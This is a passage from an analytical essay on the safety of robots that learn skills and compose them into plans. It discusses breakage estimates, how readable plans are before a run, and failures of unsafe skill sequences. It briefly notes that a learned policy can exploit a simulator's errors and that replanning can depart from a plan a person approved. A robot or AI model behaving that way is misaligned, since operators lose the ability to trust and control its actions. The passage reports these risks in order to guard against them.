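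Later studies on physical robots give stronger evidence that robots can handle hard tasks, but weaker evidence for composition. SPIN did well on hard tasks, but with a single policy trained on composed plans for those tasks. Liang and colleagues planned with learned outcome models but used engineer-written skills, and PACTS recombined skills learned from demonstrations. The full argument requires a robot that learns its skills from success signals alone and then combines them for a new task on real hardware, and none of these robots did that.

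### Fewer attempts, but not no risk

Pierrot and colleagues recommend their method for places where interaction is dangerous, and avoiding trial and error removes many chances for an accident. If one attempt in 10,000 breaks something, practising the higher-level tasks on a real arm for the 4.2 million attempts assumed in the 97-day estimate would cause about 420 breakages, all of which composition avoids. But the 750,000 episodes for the skills and the outcome model would still cause 75, and probably more, because a robot moves most erratically when it starts learning. Most of the remaining safety benefit must therefore come from learning the skills in a simulator.

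Composition also produces a plan that people can read before the robot moves. Pierrot and colleagues note that the names of AlphaNPI-X's higher-level skills describe what the robot is going to do over many steps. A single large policy given the instruction "make tea" provides no such plan. However, a step such as "move block 2 to the blue zone" does not specify the path, speed or force.

Replanning makes it less useful to inspect a plan beforehand. AlphaNPI-X did best when it planned again after every atomic skill, but a robot that does this may abandon the plan a person approved. An operator could limit in advance which skills the robot may switch to, or approve every change, which would require watching the robot throughout.

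Skills that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in sequence. Suppose "put down the glass" may leave the glass anywhere on a table, and "wipe the table" sweeps a cloth across the whole surface. Each skill passes its own tests, but wiping after putting down the glass can knock it to the floor. The postcondition for wiping requires only that the table be clean, so the robot counts the attempt as a success. A precondition that the table is empty would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the problem, and the number of possible sequences grows too quickly with the size of the library to test them all on a robot.

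Experiments on composed skills mostly report success rates, which don't distinguish a harmless miss from a broken glass. The causes of failure are more informative. SPIN's failures on the real arm all came from unwanted contact or too much force, which could injure someone if the robot were handling a knife or a pan of hot oil.

The first run on a physical robot is still a trial, however much planning comes before it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy which has learned to exploit a simulator's errors can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. People are also among the hardest things to simulate. Simulated people usually follow fixed patterns or react in simple ways, so a plan that looks safe around them may be unsafe around a real person who reaches for the same cup as the robot.

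Some safeguards work even when the plan is wrong. A controller can limit force and speed, and people can stay out of reach during early runs. Abbatematteo and colleagues limited force in their drawer and door skills. A short series of successful runs doesn't justify removing these safeguards. If 20 independent trials cause no damage, the true rate of damaging runs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 120 trials without damage, it could still be about 2.5%.
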